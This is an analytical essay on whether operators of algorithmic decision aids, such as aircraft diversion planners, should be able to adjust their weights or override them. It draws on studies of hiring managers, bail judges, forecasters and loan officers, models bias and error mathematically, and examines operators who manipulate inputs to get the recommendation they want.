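The argument that people use an algorithm more when they can adjust its advice accepts that their changes may make the advice somewhat less accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured both the increase in use and the loss of accuracy. They gave the maths-test task to 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, who chose between advice from a statistical model and advice from another person. The two were equally accurate, and participants knew it. Some participants had to accept the advice, while others could change it as much as they liked.

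People chose the model 66% of the time even when they could not adjust it. Letting them adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points. It also raised the average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, a statistically significant difference.

Participants with this option changed 63% of the forecasts they received, but they were slightly less likely to change those with large errors. Sele and Chugunova classed about a quarter of the forecasts as large errors, meaning they were at least 26 percentiles from the truth. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the rest. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the large errors and 11.3 for the others.

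This design could show the harm from giving people control but not the main benefit. Anyone who rejected the model received equally good advice from a person, so greater use of the model could not improve the forecasts. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, the alternative was a participant's own, much worse forecast. As a rough guide, suppose that people forecasting alone are off by 24.5 percentiles, as in the third study, and that half of a group follows an unchangeable model that is off by 17.4. If control raised the model's error to 18.0, about 55% of the group would have to follow it to keep the group's average error the same. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first two studies, control increased use of the model by over 20 percentage points, which would have easily outweighed the added error.

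The participants also had no information that the model lacked, and they got no feedback on their accuracy during the task. A captain who has just spoken to the cabin crew may know why a recommendation is wrong, but that doesn't show whether professionals' changes usually help.

### From online forecasters to operators

These results are hard to apply to pilots or dispatchers, mainly because participants without control had to promise in advance to accept 20 forecasts they had not seen. Operators with locked settings can still see each recommendation and reject it, which gives them more control over the outcome than someone who can move a forecast by 2 percentiles.

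Operators are more like the fourth group in Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, who saw each of the model's forecasts and could change it freely. Their answers differed from the model's by only 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see the model's forecasts. They also made smaller errors than the group that could change nothing. Showing people the advice and letting them override it was enough to get most of them to use it. These experiments therefore support the right to override much more strongly than they support adjustable weights.

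Trained operators may also start out trusting algorithms less than lay people do. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people generally followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. If pilots are similar, there is more room to increase their use of a system than the experiments with lay people suggest.

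Professionals may reject advice to protect their reputations, a motive that anonymous online participants lack. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the best workers sometimes know better than an algorithm and should override it, while the weakest never know better. Overriding the algorithm therefore looks like a sign of skill, and weak workers do it too often in order to appear skilled. The model does not include adjustable settings, but they would give these workers another way to look like experts. A dispatcher might then use the tool more often but change its weights for no good reason.

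Extra work can also put people off. In the vending machine experiment, workers gave the added burden as their main reason for not following the advice, even though they had incentives to increase sales, according to a summary published by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2022). Sliders would add to that burden. The six dispatchers and pilots at NASA's ground station took longer over each decision with the new features and were only slightly more willing to rely on the ACFP, far short of a 20-point jump in use.

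The experiments also had low stakes, since most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were competing for a bonus of a dollar or less in a single session. A pilot responsible for the lives on board might insist on control, or might prefer to follow a tested default that is easier to defend afterwards. The experiments do not show which is more likely, or whether people still like having a slider once they are used to it.

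### Token controls

If people care so little about how much they can change, a company could offer a slider that changes almost nothing and still gain most of the extra use while avoiding most of the errors. The paper on the share-price experiment suggests testing whether the illusion of control alone would work.

Dietvorst and colleagues did not create such an illusion, because their participants knew the limit on their adjustments and had to type it out before choosing. The result supports small controls whose limits are clear to the user, but it gives no evidence about controls that appear to do more than they do.

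A token slider can mislead operators, even if it helps them choose a good airport by getting them to follow a default ranking that is better than their own judgement. Operators also use sliders to learn how firm a recommendation is. In the worked example with airports A, B and C, suppose the slider for time runs from "low" to "high" but moves the weight only from 0.33 to 0.37. B stays first at every setting. A pilot who moves the slider to "high" would reasonably conclude that B is best even when time matters most, although a weight of 0.70 would put A first. The pilot, who is responsible for the decision, would then be relying on false evidence. Labelling the slider with its true range would avoid this, though it might make the slider less appealing.

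Companies can also encourage people to use a system without adding a control. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithms partly because they assume algorithms cannot learn from mistakes, and that pointing out an algorithm's ability to learn makes people more willing to use it. A company could honestly say that a diversion tool with fixed presets learns only if engineers reviewed past diversions and corrected the weights.

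## When do operators' changes improve on the default?

Unlike the people in the forecasting experiments, an operator may have information that the software lacks. Whether the operator should change the weights depends on how much the best weights for this flight differ from the default and how accurately the operator can judge that difference.

### Bias, error and variation

Suppose that each flight has a best weight on flying time, which differs from the default by an amount d. The default is right on average, so d varies from flight to flight around an average of zero, with variance V (the average of d²). The operator estimates d as d + b + e, where b is a constant bias, such as a habit of overrating speed, and e is a random error, independent of d, with average zero and variance E. The operator then changes the weight by their full estimate.

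Suppose also that the loss from a wrong weight is the square of its distance from the best one, so a weight that is off by 0.2 costs four times as much as one that is off by 0.1. If nobody touches the default, the average loss is V. If the operator changes it, the new weight misses by b + e, and the average loss is b² + E. Control therefore beats the default when

b² + E < V

As an invented example, suppose V is 0.0100, so the best weight is typically about 0.10 above or below the default, and E is 0.0036, a typical error of 0.06. An operator with a bias of 0.05 has an average loss of 0.0025 + 0.0036 = 0.0061 and improves on the default. An operator with a bias of 0.09 has an average loss of 0.0081 + 0.0036 = 0.0117 and does worse than the default. An operator with a bias of 0.08 does as well as the default on average.

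An operator who improves the weights in one system can make them worse in another. Good presets reduce V, because each preset is already close to the best weights for its kind of emergency. If V falls from 0.0100 to 0.0050, the operator with a bias of 0.05 starts to make the weights worse, even though their skill hasn't changed.

Operators who know that they make mistakes should make only part of the change that seems needed. If they move the weight half as far, they leave half of d uncorrected, but they also halve the bias and the error. Squaring turns each half into a quarter, so the average loss is (V + b² + E)/4. For the operator with a bias of 0.09, the average loss is 0.0054, which is lower than the loss from the default or from the less biased operator who makes full changes.

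Real rankings change less smoothly than those in the model. In the example with airports A, B and C, a small change to the weight on time had no effect, but a moderate one put a dangerous runway at the top. The model also assumes that errors are the same size on every flight, although people's judgment may be worst in the unusual cases where the default is most wrong.

### Freedom up to a limit

A company can let operators change a setting within limits, rather than locking it or freeing it completely. Economists call the question of how much freedom to give someone the delegation problem, which Bengt Holmström began to study formally in the 1970s. In the basic version, an employee knows the facts of each case but wants something slightly different from what the employer wants. The employer cannot check the facts, so it can only decide which actions to allow.

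Suppose a captain always wants a somewhat larger safety margin than the airline thinks worthwhile. The best margin is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the captain knows it exactly but prefers one that is 0.2 higher. The loss is again the square of the distance from the best margin.

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Full freedom | 0.040 |
| Freedom up to a cap of 0.8 | 0.029 |

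A fixed value makes no use of what the captain knows. With full freedom, the captain always chooses a value 0.2 too high, a loss of 0.2² = 0.040. The cap makes no difference when the best value is below 0.6, because the captain wants less than 0.8. When the best value is between 0.6 and 1, the captain wants more than 0.8 but has to choose 0.8. The best values in that range average 0.8, so the cap removes the bias there. The cap discards some of the captain's knowledge, but the result is never off by more than 0.2 and is usually closer. The average loss with the cap is 0.6 × 0.040 + 0.4 × 0.0133 = 0.029.

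The cap has to be set at the right level, since a cap of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.056, which is worse than no cap. In this example the best cap is always 1 minus the bias. If the captain leaned upward by 0.3, the loss would be 0.090 with full freedom and 0.083 with a fixed value, so a company that compared only those two would lock the setting, even though a cap of 0.7 would reduce the loss to 0.054. Once the bias reaches 0.5, even the best cap does no better than a fixed value.

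These results assume that the company knows the direction and size of the bias and that the captain makes no random errors. The figure for full freedom also assumes that the captain can go above 1. If the scale ended at 1, the loss under full freedom would be 0.035. If some captains lean upward and others downward, the company needs a limit at each end. With a cap of 0.8 meant for biased captains, an unbiased captain also loses about 0.003 on average.

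### Hiring managers who overruled a test

The evidence from professionals at work covers overrides but not changes to weights. The same quantities determine whether either one helps, but a change to the weights can also increase the loss on later flights if the operator forgets to undo it. If an operator with a bias of 0.05 does not restore the default, the average loss on the next, unrelated flight is V + (V + b² + E) = 0.0261. This is 0.0161 more than under the default, enough to cancel the gains from about four successful adjustments.

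*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and the firms encouraged but did not require hiring managers to use the ratings. The data cover 445 managers, about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 people hired after the test was introduced. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating while a higher-rated applicant went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

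The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half the workers left within 99 days, and the firms paid for several weeks of training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter, even though managers still made the final hiring decisions.

Hoffman and colleagues found that managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average (roughly, higher than five managers in six) hired people who stayed 6 to 7% less time. The pattern held among managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants. Managers may make exceptions because they have learned something in an interview or because they are biased. The finding suggests that they don't act only on better information, since those who made more exceptions would then hire better people.

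A more direct comparison looks at applicants from the same pool, in cases where a manager hired a red applicant first and a passed-over green or yellow applicant in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed about 4% longer than those yellows, a gap that chance could explain. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour in the six firms that measured it, so managers don't seem to have been trading longer stays for faster work.

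The firms did not assign discretion at random. The data also do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had declined would appear to have made an exception. The results held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with enough greens to fill every vacancy, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation. They did not identify a group of managers whose exceptions helped, but they warn that strict limits could hurt managers who have useful information. They also expect discretion to be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

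### The judges who beat the algorithm

Some professionals improve on an algorithm's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found this in a study of 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial. The law required judges to consider only the risk that a released defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

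A judge may override the algorithm to release more or fewer people overall, which is like moving a threshold, or because they disagree about who is dangerous, which is like changing the ranking. Angelova and colleagues separated these two reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, they would compare a judge who releases 80% of defendants with the algorithm releasing the 80% it scores as safest. A judge who is stricter than the designers but agrees with the ranking would therefore perform the same as the algorithm.

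A detained defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores, because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The rest did worse, and nearly 70% of all judges made overrides no better than random choices.

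The successful judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode about as often, in similar cases. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After a defendant in one of their earlier cases was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, although that arrest gave almost no information about the next case. In the model's terms, extra information had increased their error.

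A court could not simply give discretion to the best tenth of its judges, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show who belongs in that group, even with an average of about 600 cases each. An airline would have far fewer diversions from which to judge a dispatcher.

The judges also had less information than a captain usually does. Most decided from a written report before a hearing that typically lasted under five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The study is therefore a severe test of discretion, because the judges missed much of what they could have learned by asking.

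### New products and old ones

Whether an operator's change helps can depend as much on the kind of case as on the operator. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer that let its merchants override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining products.

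Merchants' overrides are more likely to help when a product is new, probably because a tool that learns from past sales has little data on it. A merchant may know, for example, that a popular car model is about to reach the age when a certain part wears out. For a part with ten years of steady sales, the data already contain most of what the merchant knows, so an override mainly adds error.

A field experiment with 553 workers at a large Chinese vending machine retailer tested a limit on overrides. Some workers could not override the system, some could override it freely, and others could make at most two downward overrides per machine. Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but cut sales by 1.19%. The limited overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without harming sales, because workers chose more carefully which products to change. As at the car parts retailer, discretion helped most with products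 in their growth stage. It also helped experienced workers more than others.

As in the delegation result, limited freedom did better than full freedom, though here the limit was on the number of changes, not their size. Hoffman and colleagues mention later theoretical work by Alex Frankel in which capping the number of exceptions can be a firm's best policy. When people can make only a few changes, they have a reason to save them for the cases they are surest about.

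### Large changes, small changes and optimism

Company forecasters override software so often that researchers can compare one kind of change with another. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at a food company, a drug company, a cleaning products maker and a retailer, all based in Britain. Software produced each forecast, and staff could then change it. Staff at the food company changed 91% of theirs.

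Outside the retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones, and over a third of upward changes were in the wrong direction. If the three companies had allowed only downward changes, the gain would have been over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin do not recommend banning upward changes, since forecasters sometimes have good reasons to expect higher sales, such as a promotion that the software has no data on.

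They explain that forecasters need a good reason to make a large change, because they will have to answer for it if it goes wrong, whereas many small changes seem to be a way of showing that they are doing their job. They attribute the worse results of upward changes to people expecting too much of promotions and picking up the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales.

The model of bias and error predicts much the same pattern without any difference in nerve. Suppose an operator makes a change of x. The default's loss is d² and the new loss is (d − x)², so the change reduces the loss by 2xd − x². If d and e both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of d, given a change of x, is r(x − b), where r = V/(V + E). The expected gain is then

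x[(2r − 1)x − 2rb]

With V, E and the bias of 0.05 as before, r is about 0.735, and changes of different sizes have these effects:

| Change | Expected effect compared with the default |
|---|---|
| Up by 0.10 | Loss rises by 0.003 |
| Up by 0.30 | Loss falls by 0.020 |
| Down by 0.10 | Loss falls by 0.012 |
| Down by 0.30 | Loss falls by 0.064 |

An upward change smaller than about 0.16 does harm on average, because much of it is bias. An operator makes a downward change only after seeing something strong enough to outweigh their own optimism. A dispatcher who tends to favour speed should therefore be most suspicious of small increases in the weight on time, and an airline that reviews the changes should look at those first.

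The retailer's staff often raised the figures on purpose, to estimate how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand rather than to predict the most likely level of sales. They seemed to be much worse forecasters because their upward changes more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. A sensible change can look like a mistake when it is measured against the wrong goal, as may have happened with the six people who planned drone missions. However, the retailer's staff still called the results "forecasts", had never settled what risk of running out was acceptable, and had not checked whether they were ordering too much.

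The companies in Fildes and Goodwin's study also missed a chance to learn from their changes, because none of them kept an effective record of the reasons. In a separate survey, 69% of companies said that they kept one.

Later data give little reason to think that forecasters have improved. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products, and upward changes again did worse. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. A statistical correction for their bias improved the changed forecasts, which suggests that the changes contained some useful information as well as optimism.

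Changes can also look useful because the default is poor. In research described by Columbia Business School, a company let local staff adjust its list prices. It could have earned up to 27% more by using the information behind those list prices to set a separate price for each market. That figure is an estimate, not a trial result. Still, if local staff mostly adjust for market differences that head office could have calculated, improving the default may be worth more than letting them change it.

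### Loan officers, social workers and case managers

Field studies from 2025 and 2026 are more favourable to discretion. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a child protection agency in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 children in the trial, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of going into foster care. The teams were free to ignore the score.

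Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, though the agency investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Meeting notes suggest that seeing the score, which came from past records, led workers to talk more about custody, siblings, and changes in the family. Almost all the benefit came from complex cases, such as those where the notes mentioned uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

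The trial compared workers who had the algorithm's score with workers who did not, so it does not directly show that workers' discretion improved on the algorithm. The agency could not legally let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done and concluded that workers with the score probably did better. That conclusion depends on their statistical assumptions, but it is plausible, since the workers had the caller's new report and the algorithm did not.

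In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) made a more direct comparison at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. They randomly gave analysts lists of cases chosen either by their managers or by an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Managers used their discretion for matching, presumably by giving cases to the analysts who could handle them best. Unlike the bail judges, these managers could observe the same people at work day after day.

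*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which a human banker had the final say over investment advice produced by AI. The bankers did not override the AI's advice inefficiently, despite a common concern that they would. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports an experiment with people evaluating loan applications. Their overrides improved decisions mainly when they noticed that the algorithm was inconsistent, and disagreeing with it too much made decisions worse.

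Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* which overrides increased profit at a Chinese small-business lender, where loan officers could change the AI's recommended loan amount, interest rate and length. On 18,490 loans approved in 2024, profit averaged 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. The officers' terms were more profitable on 57% of the loans.

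The AI's profit is hypothetical, and the comparison may overstate the officers' advantage. They approved loans that were 27% larger on average, and the main calculation assumes that under the AI's lower limits customers would have borrowed proportionately less and defaulted just as often. The differences between kinds of loan are more informative than the overall average. The table shows how much the officers' advantage over the AI changed, in percentage points of the loan amount, when a loan had the feature named. These are statistical associations, since nobody assigned the features at random.

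| Feature of the loan | Change in the officers' advantage |
|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Officer explained unusual cash flows or a lawsuit | +0.44 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approving loans | −0.70 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |
| Officer decided at the busiest time of day | −0.23 |

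A person can learn about family support or the reason for an odd payment from a conversation. Loans from other lenders are already in the data, and Chen and colleagues expected the AI to handle them better. The officers' ties to borrowers and their need to keep up with colleagues are biases in the model's sense, because they influence decisions for reasons unrelated to the merits of the loan.

### Information, feedback and the size of a change

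The most consistent difference between good and bad changes is whether the operator has relevant information that the system lacks. The best judges, the merchants with new products and the loan officers who had talked to a borrower's family all had such information. The less successful judges also used facts that the algorithm did not use, but those facts did not predict what defendants would do. Operators can test a change by naming the missing fact and saying which way it should move the recommendation. They could do this if they saw that a patient had stopped breathing, for example, but not if they only had a hunch.

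In the evidence on size, large changes do better than small ones, but only because people in ordinary jobs make large changes when they have strong reasons. If a rule required large changes, operators would make them without strong reasons too. Such a rule would also conflict with the delegation result, in which stopping an operator from going too far improves decisions. A company can apply both findings by discouraging trivial changes and setting an outer limit that leaves room for the changes that new information justifies.

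Prompt feedback probably also matters, though none of these studies gave it to some people and withheld it from others. Hoffman and colleagues point out that the hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to notice their mistakes. The bail judges could learn only from the defendants they released. A judge who wrongly detained someone never found out, and could go on believing the decision had prevented a crime.

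In July 2024 the Chinese lender began assessing its officers on how many of their loans defaulted as well as on how many they approved. The harm associated with a shared home town then fell from 1.57 percentage points to 0.31, and notes about family support became more valuable. But the harm associated with peer pressure and with deciding at busy times grew. The company did not introduce the policy at random, so other events in 2024 may explain part of the shift. The shift suggests that making people answer for results can reduce favouritism, but may also add to the pressure on someone who is already overloaded.

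### How far this applies to pilots

Evidence of this kind is scarce for pilots. NASA's experiments did not measure whether pilots with sliders chose better airports, and Layton and colleagues used only four cases, which they designed themselves. Neither team had records of thousands of real decisions with known outcomes.

The field studies give reasons for both hope and doubt about captains' changes. Other professionals did best when they had new facts, and a captain often has these from the cabin or the instruments. But a captain may go years between diversions and so gets little practice at judging when to overrule a ranking. Time pressure may also make captains' judgment worse, as it did for loan officers at the busiest hour.

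An airline could collect better evidence from its dispatchers, who handle many flights. For each diversion, it would need to record the default ranking, the changed settings, the reason given and the result. Nearly every diversion ends in a safe landing, so the airline would need to compare finer results, such as the time until the patient reached a hospital. It could also use weather and runway records to judge, within limits, how a landing at the rejected airport would have gone, whereas courts cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

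## Can operators tune a system to give the answer they want?

A log of changed settings is hard to interpret if some dispatchers choose an airport first and adjust the weights afterwards. In the worked example with airports A, B and C, suppose the dispatcher wants A because the airline has a base there. The preset ranks B first. The dispatcher raises the weight on time from 0.35 to 0.50 and gets C, tries 0.60 and gets C again, then tries 0.70, gets A and sends the route to the cockpit. If the software saves only the final query, the record will show only that the software recommended A.

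An override would have sent the aircraft to the same place, but it would have shown that the operator disagreed with the recommendation. Operators with the final say can act against a recommendation, so their main reason to change the settings until it matches their choice is to avoid explaining the decision. They have this reason when a company questions every override but never looks at the settings.

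### Different motives, same log

An honest dispatcher could make the same changes, because testing how far the weights must move before the ranking changes is a sensible check. If A won only when time had about two-thirds of the total weight, an honest dispatcher would return to B unless the patient's condition justified such an extreme setting. The two dispatchers differ in what they would have done if the ranking had come out differently, which a log can't record.

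A dispatcher can also do this without realising it. Someone who prefers the aircraft at the home base may sincerely come to believe that minutes matter more than usual today. They question the ranking while the base is third and stop once it is first. The pilots in Layton and colleagues' study similarly tested the alternative route more severely than the suggested one, although in that case the favoured answer came from the computer.

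Pay can bias professional judgement towards the answer it rewards. Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran an experiment in which loan officers in India made 14,675 lending decisions on real applications under different pay schemes. Officers whose pay rewarded approvals gave applications better risk ratings. Some may have inflated the ratings knowingly, but the pay may also have changed how risky the loans looked to them. Asking officers affected in this second way to explain their ratings will not expose the bias, because they believe the reasons they give.

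Trying several sets of weights makes the software's agreement weaker evidence, even if the operator doesn't mean to rig the result. If each of ten sets had an independent 10% chance of putting a poor airport first, at least one would do so about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real sets of weights are not independent, but an operator who sees how each change affects the ranking can learn in a few steps which changes favor the answer they want. With a language model, asking again might be enough to get it.

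### Loan officers who tried again

The most detailed evidence of this behaviour comes from a large European bank. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications made between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank relied only on hard information, meaning facts that someone can in principle check, such as income and debts. A loan officer entered the customer's details into software, which rated the application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected it if the rating was worse than a cut-off.

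Officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating. They had a financial incentive to do so, because their bonus, worth up to 25% of their salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans and not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan approved earned an officer about 20 times as much as improving its rating by one step. The bank also ranked its officers every week. Its official systems kept only the last attempt, but one risk-management system stored every attempt, which most officers did not know.

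The 5,634 officers made 442,255 attempts, or 1.83 per application. At least half of the applications had only one attempt, while one had 69. Even customers with the best possible first rating averaged about 1.5 attempts, so trying again was not suspicious in itself. On 1 January 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the economy, but left the officers' targets unchanged.

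| First rating | Average attempts, cut-off at 14 | Average attempts, cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The number of attempts jumped between ratings 14 and 15 under the old rule, and between 11 and 12 under the new one. Officers made 0.83 more attempts on average for a customer rated 12 once that rating meant rejection. After Berg and colleagues accounted for differences between loans, customers and officers, applications that failed at first still received about 30% more attempts. Larger loans, which earned larger fees, also received more attempts. About 16% of the applications that failed at first had passed by the last attempt.

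### Correcting mistakes or hiding debts

These figures alone do not prove manipulation. An honest officer has more reason to recheck a rejection than an approval. An officer who rechecks only rejections will mostly find mistakes that hurt the customer, so honest corrections would also raise ratings.

Loan defaults are a better test of whether the extra attempts made the data more accurate. If the attempts did, customers with the same final rating should have defaulted about equally often, regardless of how many attempts the officer made. The table shows the share of loans that defaulted within 12 months.

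| Cut-off | Final rating | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11 | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| 14 | 12 | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| 14 | 14 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 11 | 9 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 11 | 10 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| 11 | 11 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

Only the two gaps at the cut-off are statistically significant. Rating 11 is especially informative because it went from safe under the old rule to borderline under the new one, and the gap there grew from 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points. The comparison may understate the problem, because an officer who succeeded after changing just one figure would count among those with one or two attempts.

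The gap may have another cause. Each rating covers a range of risk, and a customer who barely qualifies for an 11 is riskier than one in the middle of the range. Honest corrections that left customers barely qualifying could therefore produce some extra defaults.

Other findings are harder to explain as honest correction. Loans defaulted more often when officers made their attempts in quick succession, which suggests the officers were not stopping to check documents. Lowering a customer's recorded debts and living costs predicted default, but raising income and assets did not. Officers had to document extra income but could reduce debts by leaving some out. A customer's first rating predicted default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not, although a real correction should have added information.

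One application from 4 May 2009 shows how this could work. A customer wanted €4,000 and had recorded debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, which gave a rating of 12, one step too poor. Eleven minutes later the officer raised the income to €1,950, which made no difference. The officer then cut the debts to €10,000 and got an 11, but rejected that version by hand. The officer next tried €19,000, got a 12 again, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The last four attempts took less than two minutes. The final figure is hard to explain as a correction. A single case doesn't show how common this was, but the default rates suggest it was not rare.

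*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, concludes that manipulation was widespread. Low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year. The incentives reduced the bank's return on equity (its profit relative to its owners' capital) by 1.5 percentage points.

All these officers received volume-based pay, so the study can't compare them with colleagues on a fixed salary. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examined a controlled experiment in which a company switched officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. The officers who switched made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. These officers also gained more influence over approvals, so the results don't isolate manipulation, but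 they support the view that pay was an important cause.

### What the bank's locked formula did not prevent

The bank had locked both its formula and its cut-off, but loan officers still manipulated ratings by changing the inputs. Locking a diversion tool's weights would likewise not stop a determined operator who also enters some of the data. The tool can take runway lengths and distances from a database, but it may depend on the crew for the patient's condition. At the bank, officers made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account records that officers could not edit.

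The study doesn't show how often people would manipulate weights if they could. They might do it more readily than the loan officers falsified debts, because an auditor can prove that a recorded debt is false but can't prove that a weight is. But pilots and dispatchers may have less reason to manipulate weights, since they can usually override a recommendation, while the loan officers had no other way to get a rejected customer approved.

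### Pressure from above

Pressure for a particular answer may also come from the people who control the settings. Press reports from 2024 describe such pressure in the Israeli military's use of a system called Lavender. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports that the system marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) says that Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how closely the data about them resemble data about known militants. The military can set a threshold above which people become targets.

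Abraham's article draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the score threshold for targets changed with demand, so the army attacked people with lower scores when it ran short, and that officers were under constant pressure to supply more names. Abraham reports that the system marked as many as 37,000 people and that officers knew it made errors in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to everyone on the list, about 3,700 people were there by mistake. Lowering the threshold below the one used to measure that rate would add people who look less like known militants, so the share of errors would probably rise. One officer said that reviewing a target took about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, a check that would have caught few of the errors.

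The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. If that is correct, the IDF had no such threshold to lower.

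Outsiders can't settle the disagreement. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems. The threshold's values, who changed it and how often therefore remain unverified. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) describes interviews with 24 soldiers for a documentary, but one of the film's directors wrote the original article, so the film is not an independent check. A Washington Post investigation, also carried by the NZ Herald, used more than a dozen sources and internal documents. In it, the researcher Steven Feldstein said the IDF seemed to have lowered its threshold for acceptable civilian casualties, which is a separate limit from Lavender's score.

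The prime minister also reportedly pressed for more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion article strongly critical of the war, cites an Israeli newspaper's report of a cabinet meeting about two days after the war began. When the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. This exchange does not show that anyone lowered Lavender's threshold in response.

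If the reports about the threshold are right, preventing front-line analysts from changing it would not have helped, because the pressure came from their superiors. The same could happen on a smaller scale at an airline. Managers who wanted fewer expensive diversions could reduce the preset's weight on medical care, and every crew would then get the altered ranking. Letting dispatchers see and raise that weight would be a safeguard.

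### What might tempt a pilot or dispatcher

A dispatcher might favour an airport where the airline has staff and spare aircraft, to save fuel and protect the schedule. A pilot at the end of a long trip might want to get to the home base. Some of these considerations are legitimate, and the ACFP already counts maintenance facilities and onward connections. An operator who openly gives connections more weight is stating a priority that others can question. But raising the weight on time because it puts the home base first, while claiming to do it for the patient, is manipulation.

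The bank's officers had an unusually strong motive to tune the system and little to lose, because they passed each loan to another department and a default did not affect their pay. A pilot is on board for the landing, and so has a strong reason not to reduce the weight the system gives to landing safety. But this protects the aircraft more than the patient, since a pilot can land safely at an airport far from a hospital. A dispatcher does not share the physical risk.

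NASA's and DLR's trials can't show how often operators would give in to these temptations. They used simulators, mock-ups and video calls, and the choice of airport didn't affect anyone's journey home. The concern about pilots and dispatchers is therefore an inference from their motives and from the behaviour of loan officers.

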